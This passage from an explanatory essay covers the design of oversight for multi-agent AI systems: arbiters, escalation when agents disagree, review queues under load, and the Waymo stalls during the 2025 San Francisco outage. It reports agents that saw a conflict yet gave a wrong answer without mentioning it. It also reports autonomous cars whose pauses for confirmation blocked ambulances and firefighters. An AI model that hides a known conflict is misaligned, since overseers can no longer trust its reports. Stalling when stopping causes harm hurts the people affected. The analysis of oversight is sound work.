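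Asking agents to admit uncertainty is only a partial remedy. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often noticed a conflict early in a task, then gave a wrong final answer without resolving or mentioning the conflict. A prompt that encouraged humility often made agents admit uncertainty more, but tended to make their answers less accurate.

### When all the agents are wrong

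If agents escalate only when reports disagree, they never escalate an error that all the reports share. The table shows how often this happens at the pumping station.

| | Independent errors | C copies B |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disagree | 55% | 34% |
| All agree and are right | 44.1% | 63% |
| All agree and are wrong | 0.9% | 3% |

The second group is unanimously wrong more than three times as often as the first, and the arbiter receives no sign of these errors. An operator might nonetheless prefer the second group because it escalates less often.

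Bosse and colleagues' system probably had this problem. Three of the 100 questions checked by hand deserved annulment, which suggests about 45 of all 1,499, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 126. The system annulled only five. Many of the others probably never reached Opus, because the Gemini agents shared the habit that led them to accept an invalid source. Giving one agent a different prompt exposed more conflicts. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on at least 100.

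The same rule gives the value of checking a unanimous report. If errors are independent, 2% of unanimous reports are wrong, so a perfect check is worth 2. If C copies B, 4.5% are wrong and the check is worth 4.5. If checks cost more than that, the operator can check a random sample to estimate how often the agents are wrong together. A missing source or a reading that hasn't changed for hours can also be a useful trigger for a check.

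### Safe states that do harm

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

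In a filing to California's regulator, the CPUC, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, workers had to retrieve it. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo counted stops, and one car may have stopped several times.

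One uncertain car may do no harm by stopping on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once on crowded streets will. A car also can't stay stopped indefinitely. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes traffic jams that several Waymo cars caused on flooded streets that November.

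The loss from the pumping station's safe state also grows with time, because the reservoir drains while the pump is off. If the loss grows by 5 an hour, stopping for up to 7.6 hours has a lower expected loss than acting on the 62% estimate. The arbiter therefore needs a time limit on the safe state and a plan for getting new evidence before that limit. If a storm stops ten stations that serve the same town, the loss may grow much faster, so an operator should also work out what happens when many agents enter the safe state together.

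Another option is to switch to a simpler form of control that doesn't use the disputed information. At the station, a float switch could start the pump when the reservoir is low, and a pressure switch could stop it if the valve turned out to be closed. But simpler control can have risks too. When the crew of the Lufthansa A321 switched to it, they also gave up the automatic protection against a stall.

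### When too many conflicts arrive at once

A check also loses its value if the result comes too late. Suppose many stations send their conflicts to one powerful model, which takes an average of two minutes per conflict and so can handle 30 an hour. If conflicts arrive at random and handling times vary as the standard queueing model assumes, the average wait depends on the load as follows.

| Conflicts per hour | Average wait |
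|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 58 minutes |
| 30 or more | Grows without limit |

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies this kind of model to human reviewers. According to *SARC*, even a stable queue is useless if the wait is longer than the time in which an action can be reversed. When no reviewer can answer in time, the framework requires the system to deny the action, because allowing it would remove the check just when the system is busiest. But denial is only as safe as doing nothing, which can be unsafe too, as when a car waits at a dark junction for permission to cross.

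A fixed threshold for escalation works poorly when reviewers' workload changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) shows that when cases can accumulate and delays are harmful, the decision to consult an expert should depend on the length of the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that when the queue is congested, reviewers check only cases that seem more likely to contain errors. For example, suppose a mistake costs $100 and a perfect check costs $5 at quiet times but $20 at busy ones. Leaving a report with a 10% chance of error unchecked has an expected cost of $10, so the report is worth checking only at quiet times.

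Average load can be misleading, because one event may confuse many agents at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests are spread over the day, but a power cut gives much of a city's fleet the same problem within minutes. The backlog also affected Waymo's line for emergency services, where a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

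Waymo says it has since improved its staffing for major incidents, and it has also made a change that reduces the number of requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo executive explains that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to ask for help at each dark traffic light. An operator of pumping stations could do the same. If a software update changed the meaning of "close" in every motor log, one message could settle the resulting conflicts at every station. The operator would have to verify that message carefully, because an error in it would lead the agents at every station to agree on the same wrong answer.
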